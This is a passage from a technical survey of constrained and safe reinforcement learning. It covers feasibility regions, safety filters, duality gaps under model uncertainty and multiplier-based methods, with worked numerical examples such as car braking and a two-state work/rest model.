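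The proof compares every policy with the best feasible policy, π*. During a cost step, the current policy's cost exceeds d + η, while the cost of π* is at most d. Because of this gap, reducing the cost also moves the policy closer to π* in KL divergence, apart from small errors. The initial distance is finite, so the algorithm can keep taking cost steps forever only if its reward steps move the policy away from π* again, which requires stored policies with a higher return than π*. In either case, the average return of the stored policies is close to that of π* or better.

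This argument uses bounded rewards and costs and a feasible optimal policy. The theorem does not assume Slater's condition. For finite problems, the returned policy's expected shortfall and violation after T iterations are both at most of order

√(SA) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T).

The proof also needs every policy to keep visiting all state-action pairs, so that the cost estimates converge. Each iteration takes roughly T estimation updates, so reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε⁴ updates in total.

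Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for policies represented by a two-layer neural network, but an additional error remains. This error shrinks like m^(−1/8), where m is the network's width, so halving it requires a network 256 times as wide.

Experiments compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm, each with two constraints. CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits. The primal-dual method, with a tuned step size, also satisfied the constraints but took longer and earned less reward. Its best step size differed by a factor of 10 between the tasks, whereas changing CRPO's tolerance from 0.5 to 10 on the arm task made almost no difference.

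If every policy exceeds at least one threshold by more than η and the cost estimates are accurate, CRPO never stores a policy, so it has nothing to return. This sign of infeasibility is easier to notice than a multiplier at its cap. Later work extended CRPO to uncertain transition models.

| Method | Slater's condition | Violation that the theorem bounds | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Not needed | Positive, over all episodes | Large linear program per episode |
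| Primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues | Needed | Signed, over all episodes | One policy update per episode |
| PDB-PS, fixed cost distributions | Needed for √T/ρ², not for T^(3/4) | Signed, over all episodes | One policy update per episode |
| WC-OPS, fixed cost distributions | Not needed | Positive, over all episodes | Convex program per episode |
| CRPO | Not needed | Of the returned policy, on average | Cost estimates and one policy step |

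All five still rely on bounded rewards and costs.

### Total violation and safety in every episode

A total violation of 1,000 over a million episodes could mean an excess of 0.001 in every episode or an excess of 1 in each of the first 1,000. Optimistic methods tend towards the second pattern because their margins are widest at the start, when almost any policy could still be feasible. CRPO's guarantee applies only to the policy returned at the end and does not cover training.

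To stay safe in every episode, the learner must instead add the margin to each estimated cost and run only policies that still meet the threshold. At first, it has no data to show that any policy passes this test, so it must know a safe policy in advance. Slater's condition alone is not enough, because it guarantees that a strictly feasible policy exists but does not identify one.

Slack also determines how much the learner can explore. Suppose the delivery robot knows that the service corridor has 0.2 expected collisions per shift, but knows only that a shift in the lobby can't have more than 5. If it takes the lobby with probability p, its expected number of collisions is at most 0.2(1 − p) + 5p. This stays within the threshold of 0.6 if p is at most 0.083, or about one shift in 12. Once the robot learns from data that the lobby has at most 1.4 expected collisions, p can rise to 0.33. With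 a threshold of 0.2, p would have to be zero, and the robot could never safely learn about the lobby.

The algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* combine this caution about costs with optimism about rewards. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy, every policy it runs satisfies the constraints with high probability, and the final policy's shortfall still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. Safety in every episode therefore need not worsen the dependence on T, but it does require slack in the constraints and prior knowledge of a strictly safe policy, neither of which OptCMDP and WC-OPS need.

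With continuous states, the learner also needs an initial dynamics model with a known bound on its error, as in Vignola and colleagues' work. Their algorithm draws M random dynamics models that fit both this bound and the data, and runs only policies that satisfy a tightened constraint in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one sampled model is close to the real system with high probability, so a policy that satisfies the tightened constraint in every sampled model is also safe in the real system.

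The number of samples that guarantees this is approximately

M ≈ ln(1/δ) exp( D (B²/2 + φ) ),

where D is the number of state dimensions, B limits the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For B = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 490,000 models with four dimensions and 32 trillion with ten. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in their experiments, which included a real robot, but the formal guarantee does not cover such small samples.

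## Safety required in every state

A limit on expected cost allows violations as long as they are rare enough. Some applications need a limit that holds at every step. Let h(s) measure the violation in state s, with h(s) positive when the state breaks the limit and zero or negative otherwise. The requirement is h(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t. Slater's condition requires one policy that keeps the average costs below their thresholds. With a limit at every step, whether a safe policy exists depends on the starting state, because from some states no policy can avoid a later violation.

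### A car that is safe now but cannot stop

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with emergency braking. A car moving at speed v is at distance d from a fixed obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by at most 10 m/s². The violation is h = −d, which becomes positive once the car passes the obstacle's position. Full braking stops the car within v²/20 metres, or 20 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

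| Distance at 20 m/s | Violation now | Gap left after full braking | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | −25 | 5 m | Feasible |
| 20 m | −20 | 0 m | Feasible, with no margin |
| 15 m | −15 | −5 m | Infeasible |

At 15 m from the obstacle, the car stays clear of it for at least another 0.75 seconds whatever it does. But even with full braking, it hits the obstacle after one second, at 10 m/s.

A controller that plans only a short time ahead can also move the system from a feasible state to an infeasible one. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m from an obstacle, and its controller plans half a second ahead and brakes as little as possible. The controller predicts no collision until about 10 m remain, when the car needs 20 m to stop. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, controllers that checked the limit only a few steps ahead crashed from some feasible states. Checking ten steps ahead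 almost eliminated these crashes.

### The worst future violation

The worst future violation of a state s is

V_h(s) = minπ maxₜ h(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s.

The maximum is taken over moments on the path and the minimum over policies, so V_h(s) is the smallest peak violation that any policy can achieve from s. The feasible region is the set of states with V_h(s) ≤ 0, from which some policy keeps the violation at or below zero forever. For the car, V_h = v²/20 − d, which gives −5, 0 and 5 for the three distances in the table. The region includes states with V_h = 0, so feasibility does not require slack.

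V_h satisfies a recursion:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), minₐ V_h(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst one that remains after the best next action. Ordinary value functions add up rewards over time, whereas this recursion takes a maximum. V_h therefore never exceeds the largest possible h, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) does not appear.

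A coarse version of the car shows how the recursion works. In each step the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed, and can then reduce its speed by 1. A stopped car at distance d has V_h = −d. The recursion then gives 1 − d at speed 1, 3 − d at speed 2 and 6 − d at speed 3. A car at speed 3 therefore needs six cells to stop, and if it has only five, it overshoots by one.

The recursion also has false solutions. If h never exceeds 100, for example, setting V_h to 100 in every state satisfies the equation. Learning algorithms therefore use a discounted version,

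V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), minₐ V(s′) },

which has exactly one solution when h is bounded and γ is below 1. This solution is never higher than the true V_h but can be lower, so an infeasible state may look feasible. In the coarse example, the state with speed 3 and distance 5 has a true value of 1. The discounted value is 0.90 for γ = 0.99, but −0.81 for γ = 0.8.

The scale of h affects this error. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set h to 25 in states that violate the limit and to −1 in all others. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is positive in states up to 324 steps before an unavoidable violation. If h were 1 in violating states, it would be positive only up to 68 steps before.

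### What one average constraint hides

Suppose every episode starts at 20 m/s, with the car at 25 m in 95% of episodes and at 15 m in the other 5%. Each collision has a cost of 1. A policy that always brakes fully has an expected cost of 0.05, the lowest possible.

With a threshold of 0.1, Slater's condition holds with a slack of 0.05, even though one episode in 20 starts in an infeasible state. That slack also allows the policy to crash in about 5% of the episodes that start at 25 m, if crashing earns more reward. With a threshold of 0.01, no policy is feasible. The single multiplier then keeps growing, which raises the penalty in every state, including those where the car could easily stop. A threshold of zero would require safety at every step, but it leaves no slack because the cost can't be negative.

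Zhang and colleagues, who developed the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, describe a similar problem in training. A uniform penalty usually leaves the policy too cautious in safe areas and still unsafe in dangerous ones.

### A separate multiplier for each state

One remedy is to give each state its own multiplier λ(s). Let F(s) be the worst future violation under the current policy. The multiplier update is then

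λ(s) ← max{ λ(s) + ρF(s), 0 },

where ρ is a step size. In a feasible state, the multiplier can stop rising once the policy has learned to avoid violations. In an infeasible state, F(s) is at least V_h(s) under every policy, so the multiplier grows without limit, as a single multiplier does when no policy is feasible. For the car at 15 m, where V_h is 5, it reaches at least 500 after 10,000 updates with ρ = 0.01.

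In infeasible states, the sensible goal is to minimize the violation. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *FAITH* that state multipliers recover this goal only as λ goes to infinity. At any finite λ, the policy may still allow a somewhat worse violation to gain reward.

With continuous states, a neural network has to compute the multipliers. Raising the multiplier in one state also changes it in similar states, so the network may penalise safe states near a hazard. It may also lose the penalties for dangerous states that the policy no longer visits.

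The augmented Lagrangian multiplier network addresses the resulting oscillation with two changes. First, it adds a quadratic penalty on violations, which acts immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting. Second, it uses the formula above to compute an updated multiplier for each sampled state, then trains the network to match these targets. The usual method updates the network's weights directly by gradient ascent, which can change the multipliers by quite different amounts than the formula gives.

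Zhang and colleagues tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 4 million steps and five seeds per task. It had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods they compared. Replacing the regression step with gradient ascent made training oscillate more. The learned multipliers rose with the robot's speed around obstacles, which is physically plausible if a faster robot needs more room to brake.

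The convergence proof assumes bounded returns and violation measures, a problem that is convex in the policy, and exact function approximation. It also assumes that an optimal multiplier function exists. No such function exists if the agent has a positive probability of starting in an infeasible state, so the theorem still requires feasibility.

In the experiments, F was the discounted number of violations. The method allowed F to reach 0.1 so that policies would not be overly cautious. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a single violation 230 or more steps ahead falls within this limit.

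### Different goals inside and outside the region

A more direct approach gives the policy a different goal in each region:

- If V_h(s) ≤ 0, maximise the return among policies that never violate the limit from s.
- If V_h(s) > 0, minimise the worst future violation.

This replaces the requirement of global strict feasibility, so a few infeasible starting states no longer make the whole problem infeasible, and no multiplier has to grow without limit. The car at 15 m should brake fully, while the car at 25 m can pursue its task as long as it stays inside the region.

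Yang and colleagues used this split to train a braking policy. Each update increased the return for states inside the estimated region and reduced the violation measure for states outside it. Early in training, the policy could stay safe only from a small set of states, but this set grew and was close to the full feasible region after 10,000 iterations.

Keswani and colleagues apply the same split to a fixed set of recorded data. Each transition trains the policy either to increase return or to reduce violations, so the method needs no weight to balance the two. It discards transitions where its feasibility estimates for the state and the action conflict. The method met the cost limits on every task they tested.

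### Correcting unsafe actions

FAITH uses separate networks for reward and safety. The task policy proposes an action, and the safety filter changes it as little as possible to make it safe. The task policy trains on reward alone, but with the filter in place, so it learns to work with the corrections.

To judge an action a, the method learns Q_h(s,a), the worst future violation if the agent takes a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter minimises

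‖a′ − a‖² + λ (Q_h(s,a′) + δ)₊,

where a′ is the corrected action, δ is a safety margin and (x)₊ is x if positive and zero otherwise. If no action passes the test, a large λ makes the filter choose an action close to the least harmful one. With exact minimisation, the extra predicted violation is at most D²/λ, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. For actions between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, that is 0.04. The weight λ can stay finite because a small error of this kind is acceptable.

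The first test used a simulated object that had to stay between two limits, although the reward drew it outside them. Of 4,096 random starts, 350 were infeasible. FAITH stayed safe from every feasible start. From the infeasible starts, its mean peak violation was 0.1499, equal to that of the analytically optimal controller. These results required a large enough λ. When the maximum λ was a quarter of its usual value, FAITH stayed safe from only 0.01% of the feasible starts.

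The second test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of protected areas. The robot followed walking commands in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. The barrier filter in the table corrects only the robot's walking command, using a simplified model of its motion.

| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: return |
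|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier filter, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH's advantage in walking was small, since a less cautious barrier filter was safe in 99.71% of episodes with a return of 2,362. After a strong push, FAITH sometimes made the robot fall away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance, which explains the lower return. In episodes where every controller failed, FAITH's average peak penetration was 0.153, compared with 0.165 for the best barrier filter, but this difference is small relative to the variation between episodes. The researchers also ran the controller on a real robot but collected no safety statistics.

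### Reducing risk without a multiplier

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a risk measure that is always between 0 and 1. They first convert the violation in each state to a number u(s) that is zero in safe states and approaches 1 as the violation grows. The risk of a policy then satisfies

F(s) = u(s) + γ (1 − u(s)) F(s′),

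where s′ is the next state under the policy. If the system and the policy are deterministic, F(s) is zero exactly when the policy never violates the limit from s.

Their method, CCPO, computes one update direction to increase the return and another to reduce the risk. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what remains. With exact gradients and small enough steps, each update improves both the return and the risk. Under further assumptions, including bounded rewards and a risk gradient that vanishes only at the minimum, the risk comes within any chosen tolerance of its lowest achievable value after finitely many updates. That value need not be zero, so the theorem does not require a strictly feasible policy, or even a feasible one.

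On the braking problem, CCPO stopped safely from all 15 test states, and its cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped safely, but its cost was on average 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lag and two other methods based on average costs failed to stop safely from at least one state.

CCPO also had low violation rates on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but it did not eliminate violations. On CarGoal, it had a violation rate of 0.48% and a higher return than two older methods, PPO-Lag and CPO, which had violation rates of 48% and 47%. On RacecarGoal, it had a lower violation rate than CPO (4.5% compared with 26%) but also a lower return (13.9 compared with 17.7).

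### Learning which starting conditions are feasible

A starting condition can include the initial state (for example, a car's speed), the dynamics (for example, the grip of the road) and the safety limit. A designer often does not know which starting conditions allow a safe policy. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) addresses this problem with Feasibility-Guided Exploration.

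Sampling all conditions at random gives the policy little practice with rare, difficult ones. Always training on the worst condition doesn't work either, because that condition may be impossible to handle safely. If a car starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm, every policy crashes, so training there teaches the policy nothing about milder weather.

The method therefore trains a classifier to estimate which conditions are feasible. In a deterministic system, a single safe run proves that a condition is feasible, but a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. The training data thus combine conditions from which some earlier policy was safe, which are always labelled feasible, with new runs, which are labelled by their outcome.

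Let α be the share of the first source and p the probability that the current policy is safe from a given condition. For a known feasible condition that is equally common in both sources, the ideal classifier's estimate is α + (1 − α)p. With α = 0.9, the estimate is still 0.9 if the current policy always crashes there. The estimate is zero both for impossible conditions and for feasible conditions that no policy has yet solved, so the classifier alone cannot distinguish between them.

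The training conditions therefore come from three sources:

1. The original distribution of starting conditions.
2. Conditions that the classifier currently rates as infeasible, to discover new feasible ones.
3. Conditions believed to be feasible where the current policy is likely to fail, to prevent it from forgetting them.

In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling into a gap between two platforms. As the policy mastered the flat ground, the method took more of its exploration samples at the gap, eventually a third of them. The robot learned to recover there, but it did not when trained with a competing method that sampled the gap less often.

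So and colleagues compared their method with eight others, including random sampling and training against an adversary. On difficult starting conditions in the MuJoCo simulator, their method made over 50% more conditions safe than the best existing method. Without the second source, their method found far fewer feasible conditions, and without the third, training became unstable.

These comparisons count a condition as feasible only if at least one tested method stayed safe under it, so they do not measure how much of the true feasible region remains undiscovered. The method finds conditions that allow safety and a policy that achieves it, but it has no task reward, so a designer who also wants high return needs a further step. The convergence analysis by So and colleagues relies on assumptions that neural-network training may not satisfy.

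### What these methods still assume

The definitions above mostly assume deterministic dynamics. In a random system, one safe run may be luck. If only 10% of runs under a condition are safe, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one safe run, after which Feasibility-Guided Exploration would label the condition feasible. Requiring safety forever may also be too strict. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, only 37% of runs stay safe for 1,000 steps.

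The methods also need an accurate boundary, especially because the policy with the highest return often comes close to it. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, the car's speed changes only every 0.1 seconds, so full braking from 20 m/s takes 21 m instead of 20 m. At 20.5 m, the formula gives V_h = −0.5, but the simulated car cannot stop in time. An overly cautious boundary avoids such errors but rules out many safe states. One setting that Yang and colleagues tested would require 200 m at 20 m/s.

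Learned boundaries are least reliable where data are scarce. In the braking test by Hao and colleagues, the largest errors were in rarely explored parts of the state space. FAITH keeps unsafe experiences in its training data, and Feasibility-Guided Exploration searches for conditions where the policy is likely to fail. Both therefore need a simulator or another setting where violations are harmless. Learning from recorded data avoids new violations, but the estimates are reliable only for actions similar to those in the data. None of these methods gives a formal guarantee for the trained networks.

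The violation measure should be bounded, but it must distinguish minor violations from severe ones. For the car at 15 m, full braking reduces the impact speed from 20 to 10 m/s, but a measure that records only whether a collision occurred gives both outcomes the same value. Mapping violations to a range from 0 to 1 can cause a milder version of this problem. With one constraint and all its sensitivity settings at 1, the measure used by Hao and colleagues maps violations of 5 and 10 to about 0.987 and 0.9999. The order is correct, but the difference is so small that estimation errors could hide it. This matters most in infeasible states, where the only remaining goal is to make the violation less severe.

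## Why the two assumptions are not enough under model uncertainty

A convergence or safety proof for a CMDP covers one environment. If an agent trains in a simulator and is then deployed elsewhere, its policy can exceed the cost threshold even if costs are bounded and strictly feasible policies exist in both environments.

### Slack that exists only in the simulator

Suppose the delivery robot's simulator is accurate except that real collisions are 10% more frequent. The service corridor then has 0.22 expected collisions, which still leaves a slack of 0.38 under the threshold of 0.6. But training produced the coin-flipping policy, which has exactly 0.6 expected collisions in the simulator and 0.66 in the hospital. An optimal policy with a positive multiplier meets its threshold exactly in the simulator, so it has no margin for error in the simulator, however much slack the problem has. If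 the real corridor is so much busier than the simulated one that it has 0.7 expected collisions, the slack disappears too.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the difference between real and simulated costs. For a single simulator, the bound is

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + γLW/(1 − γ).

W is the average distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. L is the maximum rate at which the real expected cost changes with the starting state. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 per metre and W = 1 millimetre, the real cost can be up to 0.099 higher than the simulated cost.

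If L is unknown, bounded costs give a much weaker limit on the extra cost. With per-step costs between 0 and 1 and transition probabilities that differ by at most ε in total variation, the extra cost is at most γε/(1 − γ)², or 9,900ε for γ = 0.99. This bound guarantees that a margin of 1 remains positive only if ε is below about 0.0001.

### An early experiment with changed dynamics

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, measured this effect in simulated control tasks. They trained agents that met their constraints in the original environment, then changed properties such as the length of a pole or the mass of a part. As the changes grew, returns fell and constraint violations increased.

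They also trained agents to expect changes in the dynamics. At each step, these agents considered the next states under the original dynamics and three altered versions, and used the worst one for the return, the cost or both. The table shows averages over six tasks with altered dynamics not seen in training. D4PG and DMPO are the underlying learning algorithms, and the overshoot is how far the cost exceeds its threshold.

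| Worst case used for | D4PG: return | D4PG: overshoot | DMPO: return | DMPO: overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

The thresholds in the tasks that the paper describes in detail were 0.1 or 0.115, so the ordinary agents' average overshoot was larger than the threshold. Planning for the worst case nearly halved the overshoot.

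In one walking task, the agents without cost protection met the constraint in the original environment, so their multipliers quickly fell to zero. The same agents violated the constraint under the altered dynamics, which the multipliers had not indicated.

### Allowing for simulator error

Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare for deployment, trains one policy across many simulators with different physical parameters. The constraint usually applies to the average cost across simulators. A policy that has a cost of 0.3 in half the simulators and 0.9 in the other half meets a threshold of 0.6, but it violates the threshold if the real system resembles the second half.

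SPiDR adds a penalty where the simulators' predictions differ. At each step, it runs the same state and action through several simulators, sums the variances of the predicted next state's components, and adds a multiple of this sum to the cost. If the multiple is large enough and the real system is close enough to the simulators, a policy that meets the penalised constraint also meets the real one. In tests on two real robots, the policies satisfied their constraints without any training on the robots.

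The penalty uses up slack, as constraint tightening does. With γ = 0.99, an average penalty of 0.004 per step uses up a slack of 0.4. This is why As and colleagues have to assume that the penalised problem is still feasible. If it is not, the only options they see are a better simulator or safe learning on the real system.

### Testing a policy before its first use

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, test each new policy before it runs, using real data from an older policy that is already operating safely. Their method, Dejavu, multiplies each recorded cost by the probability that the new policy would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability under the old policy. If the new policy gives each recorded action a probability of 0.6 and the old one 0.5, the weight is 1.2 after one step and about 6.2 after ten.

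Dejavu uses these reweighted costs to compute an upper confidence limit on the new policy's real expected cost, and approves the policy if the limit is below the threshold. The limit is valid at every sample size, so the operator can check it repeatedly and stop as soon as the policy passes. A poor simulator makes approval slower but does not weaken the guarantee.

The method divides a total error probability among an unlimited series of tests. In the simplest version, with a total of 5%, the first three tests get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. Dejavu also passes a successful test's share on to later tests.

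The guarantee needs bounded costs, a bound on the weights and a safe initial policy. If the weights are at most 10 and γ = 0.99, the reweighted cost can reach 1,000, ten times the usual range. If some weights exceed the assumed bound, the method caps them, which biases the cost estimate downward. The initial policy needs no slack, but a new policy does, because a policy whose real cost equals the threshold passes its test only with the small error probability assigned to that test.

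### A duality gap with both assumptions satisfied

A designer can instead require the constraint to hold for every model in a given set. The robust constrained problem is to maximise the worst-case return, subject to a worst-case cost of at most d. Here strong duality can fail even if rewards are bounded and a strictly feasible policy exists.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, show this with an example that has two states, which we call work and rest. The agent starts at work, where it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with a probability q between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of rest, the agent always returns to work. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at work, and the constraint requires a minimum amount of rest. With γ = 0.5, the discounted times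 at work and at rest add up to 2, so in cost form the constraint limits the discounted time at work.

If the agent tries to leave with probability x, its discounted time at work, T, satisfies

T = 1 + ½ (1 − xq) T + ¼ xq T, which gives T = 4/(2 + xq).

This is both its return and its cost. The worst model for the return is q = 0.75, because the agent leaves work most often, while the worst model for the cost is q = 0.25, because the agent gets stuck at work.

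| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay (x = 0) | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Try to leave 42.1% of the time | 1.727 | 1.900 |
| Always try to leave (x = 1) | 1.455 | 1.778 |

Let the threshold be 1.9. The policy that always tries to leave is strictly feasible with a margin of 0.122, and rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, so both standard assumptions hold. The best feasible policy tries to leave with probability 8/19, or about 42.1%, and has a worst-case return of 1.727.

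The Lagrangian is 2 − 0.1λ for always staying and 1.455 + 0.122λ for always trying to leave. At every λ, one of these two policies is best. The two values are equal at λ = 27/11 (about 2.45), so the dual value is their common value, 1.755. The duality gap is 0.027, or 1.6% of the true optimum.

Ma and colleagues report a duality gap of 21/22, but their threshold is equivalent to requiring a worst-case cost of at most 1. The lowest worst-case cost any policy can achieve is 1.778, so the problem is infeasible and the reported figure is not a valid duality gap. Their construction and conclusion still hold with a feasible threshold such as 1.9.

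The duality gap is small here but grows with the uncertainty. With γ = 0.9, a threshold of 9.96 and a success probability q between 1% and 99%, the true optimum is about 7.16 and the dual value is about 7.89, a gap of 0.73. If q is known exactly, the gap is zero.

### Why mixing policies no longer works

The standard proof of a zero gap mixes the occupancy measures of two policies and finds a single policy that produces the mixture. This policy depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose we give 55% weight to a policy that always stays and 45% to one that always tries to leave. The single policy that matches this mixture tries to leave 42.1% of the time if q = 0.25 and 37.3% of the time if q = 0.75.

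No single value of x matches the mixture in both models. With x = 0.421, the agent meets the threshold, but its worst-case return is 1.727 instead of the mixture's 1.755. With x = 0.373, it matches the mixture's return, but its worst-case cost is 1.911. The graph of the best return against the threshold therefore falls below the straight line between its endpoints, so it lacks the concavity that the standard proof requires.

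In this example, one model is the worst for every policy's return, and a different model is the worst for every policy's cost. In general, the worst model also changes with the policy, as Sun, He and colleagues (2024) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*. Mixing two policies may then fail even for the return or the cost alone.

Uncertainty does not create this problem for a single objective without constraints if the model can vary independently for each state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the value is then the same whether the policy or the worst-case model is chosen first. This result does not close the duality gap of a constrained problem, because return and cost have separate worst cases.

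A duality gap can also appear when the model is known but the cost is not summed over time. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the expected highest cost during an episode. In its example, one action gives a reward of 4 at no cost and ends the episode, while the other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and continues it. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.4, the agent must choose the first action at least 20% of the time, so the best return is 25.7. The dual value is 64.8, even though always choosing the first action is strictly feasible with a margin of 0.4. After the agent takes the second action once, it can repeat it without raising the peak cost, so the constraint is not linear in the occupancy measure.

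### Algorithms without multipliers

Ma and colleagues respond with RRPO, which adapts CRPO's switching between reward and cost to worst-case values. It keeps a target for the return and compares the current policy with this target and with the constraints, all within a tolerance:

1. If the policy passes every test, RRPO stores it and sets the target to its return.
2. If the policy violates a constraint, RRPO takes a step to reduce that cost.
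3. If only the return is too low, RRPO takes a step to increase it.

As printed, the first case includes no policy step, so with exact values the algorithm would stop improving at the first policy that passes. A natural fix would be to add a step to increase the return, as CRPO does.

The theorem assumes accurate estimates of worst-case values, bounded rewards, and a minimum probability of visiting every state under each policy's worst model. It does not use multipliers or Slater's condition. After T iterations, the shortfall in return and the constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. More training does not reduce the c term. In the two-state example, c is 0.5, so the allowed error is larger than the duality gap of 0.027 unless the constant multiplying c is below about 0.05. Ma and colleagues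 note that an earlier method by Kitamura and colleagues converges without this residual error, but more slowly.

In a grid world with a cost limit of 0.2, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe when the floor was slippery, while ordinary CRPO chose the shortest route. In a car-control task where gravity was 20% stronger than in training, RRPO exceeded the speed limit much less than CRPO.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use another approach, adapted from earlier work on robust CMDPs. If the loss measures how far the return falls short of its maximum, the method minimises the larger of two quantities:

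max{ worst-case loss / β, worst-case cost − d }.

With per-step losses between 0 and 1, the violation is at most 1/(β(1 − γ)), and the loss is no higher than that of the best feasible policy. The proof requires a feasible policy, which need not be strictly feasible. In the two-state example with β = 100, the solution has a worst-case return of about 1.734 and exceeds the threshold by about 0.0027. A larger β reduces the violation but makes the reward matter less when the policy is infeasible.

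### Closing the gap with a different policy class

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, restore strong duality by drawing one deterministic policy at random before each episode and using it throughout. They define the mixture's worst-case return as the weighted average of the individual policies' worst-case returns, and define its worst-case cost the same way. Both are then linear in the mixing weights, so the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition. In a finite problem, choosing the weights is a linear program, so feasibility alone guarantees a zero gap.

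In the two-state example, the agent tries to leave at every step in 45% of episodes and always stays in the other 55%. Its worst-case cost is 1.9 and its worst-case return is 1.755, which equals the dual value. The agent gains 0.027 by randomising once per episode instead of at every step.

Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, because the usual definition of a CMDP lets the agent randomise at each step. The change is reasonable if the operator cares about averages over many episodes, but in 55% of episodes this agent follows a policy with an expected cost of 2, which is above the threshold.

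A zero gap also does not make the problem easy to solve. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between updating the multipliers and finding the best policy for the current ones. The second step involves separate worst cases for return and cost, and the usual method of choosing the best action state by state does not work in general. Zhang and colleagues give an efficient solution for one type of uncertainty, in which the next state follows the known model except that, with a fixed probability, the transition is arbitrary.

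### Zero gap does not identify a policy

Even with a known model and a zero duality gap, the optimal multiplier λ* may not lead to a feasible policy, as the patrol example showed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at λ* may not be optimal for the constrained problem.

In the fast/slow example with a threshold of 0.5, the two actions are equally good at λ* = 1.25. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm given λ* may therefore return the policy that always plays fast, whose cost of 1 is twice the threshold.

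When there is a duality gap, even a perfect solver given the exact multiplier cannot find the constrained optimum. In the two-state example at λ = 27/11, the constrained optimum has a Lagrangian value of 1.727, lower than the 1.755 of the two extreme policies.

When the gap is zero, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid the difficulty by giving the policy the multipliers as an input. During training, the algorithm samples many multiplier values and trains a single policy to maximise the combined reward for each. During deployment, the multipliers start at zero, and the agent updates them from measured costs at fixed step intervals.

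The fast/slow agent's trained policy plays fast when λ is below 1.25 and slow when λ is above 1.25. With a step size of η, a period of fast play raises λ by 0.5η and a period of slow play lowers it by 0.3η. The agent therefore settles into about three fast periods out of every eight, which gives the optimal reward of 0.375 and a cost of 0.5.

The method satisfies the constraint in the long run by a theorem that assumes Slater's condition and bounded rewards. By the same theorem, the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the difference between a step's cost and the threshold. Here B is 0.5, so with η = 0.1 the average reward is at most 0.0125 below the optimum.

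An ordinary primal-dual method can produce similar switching if it keeps learning after deployment, but it has to relearn the policy each time. In the patrol example, the ordinary method took about 8,000 training runs to respond after a multiplier crossed the switching point, while the augmented policy switched immediately. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

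Because the updates use measured costs, this method can also correct some simulator errors. Suppose the true cost of slow play is 0.3, not the simulator's 0.2. A fixed policy that plays fast 37.5% of the time would have an average cost of 0.5625. The augmented agent's multiplier falls more slowly during slow play, so the agent plays fast only 28.6% of the time and its average cost returns to 0.5. But if the true cost of slow play is 0.6, no policy is feasible and the multiplier grows without limit. The theorem does not cover simulator errors in general, because it assumes that the trained policy is optimal for every multiplier in the environment where it runs.

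The guarantee also does not cover early violations. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero, the agent plays fast for the first 25 periods, at twice the permitted cost. If λ starts at 2 instead, the agent plays slow for the first 25 periods, and the running average cost stays below the threshold while λ is below 2.
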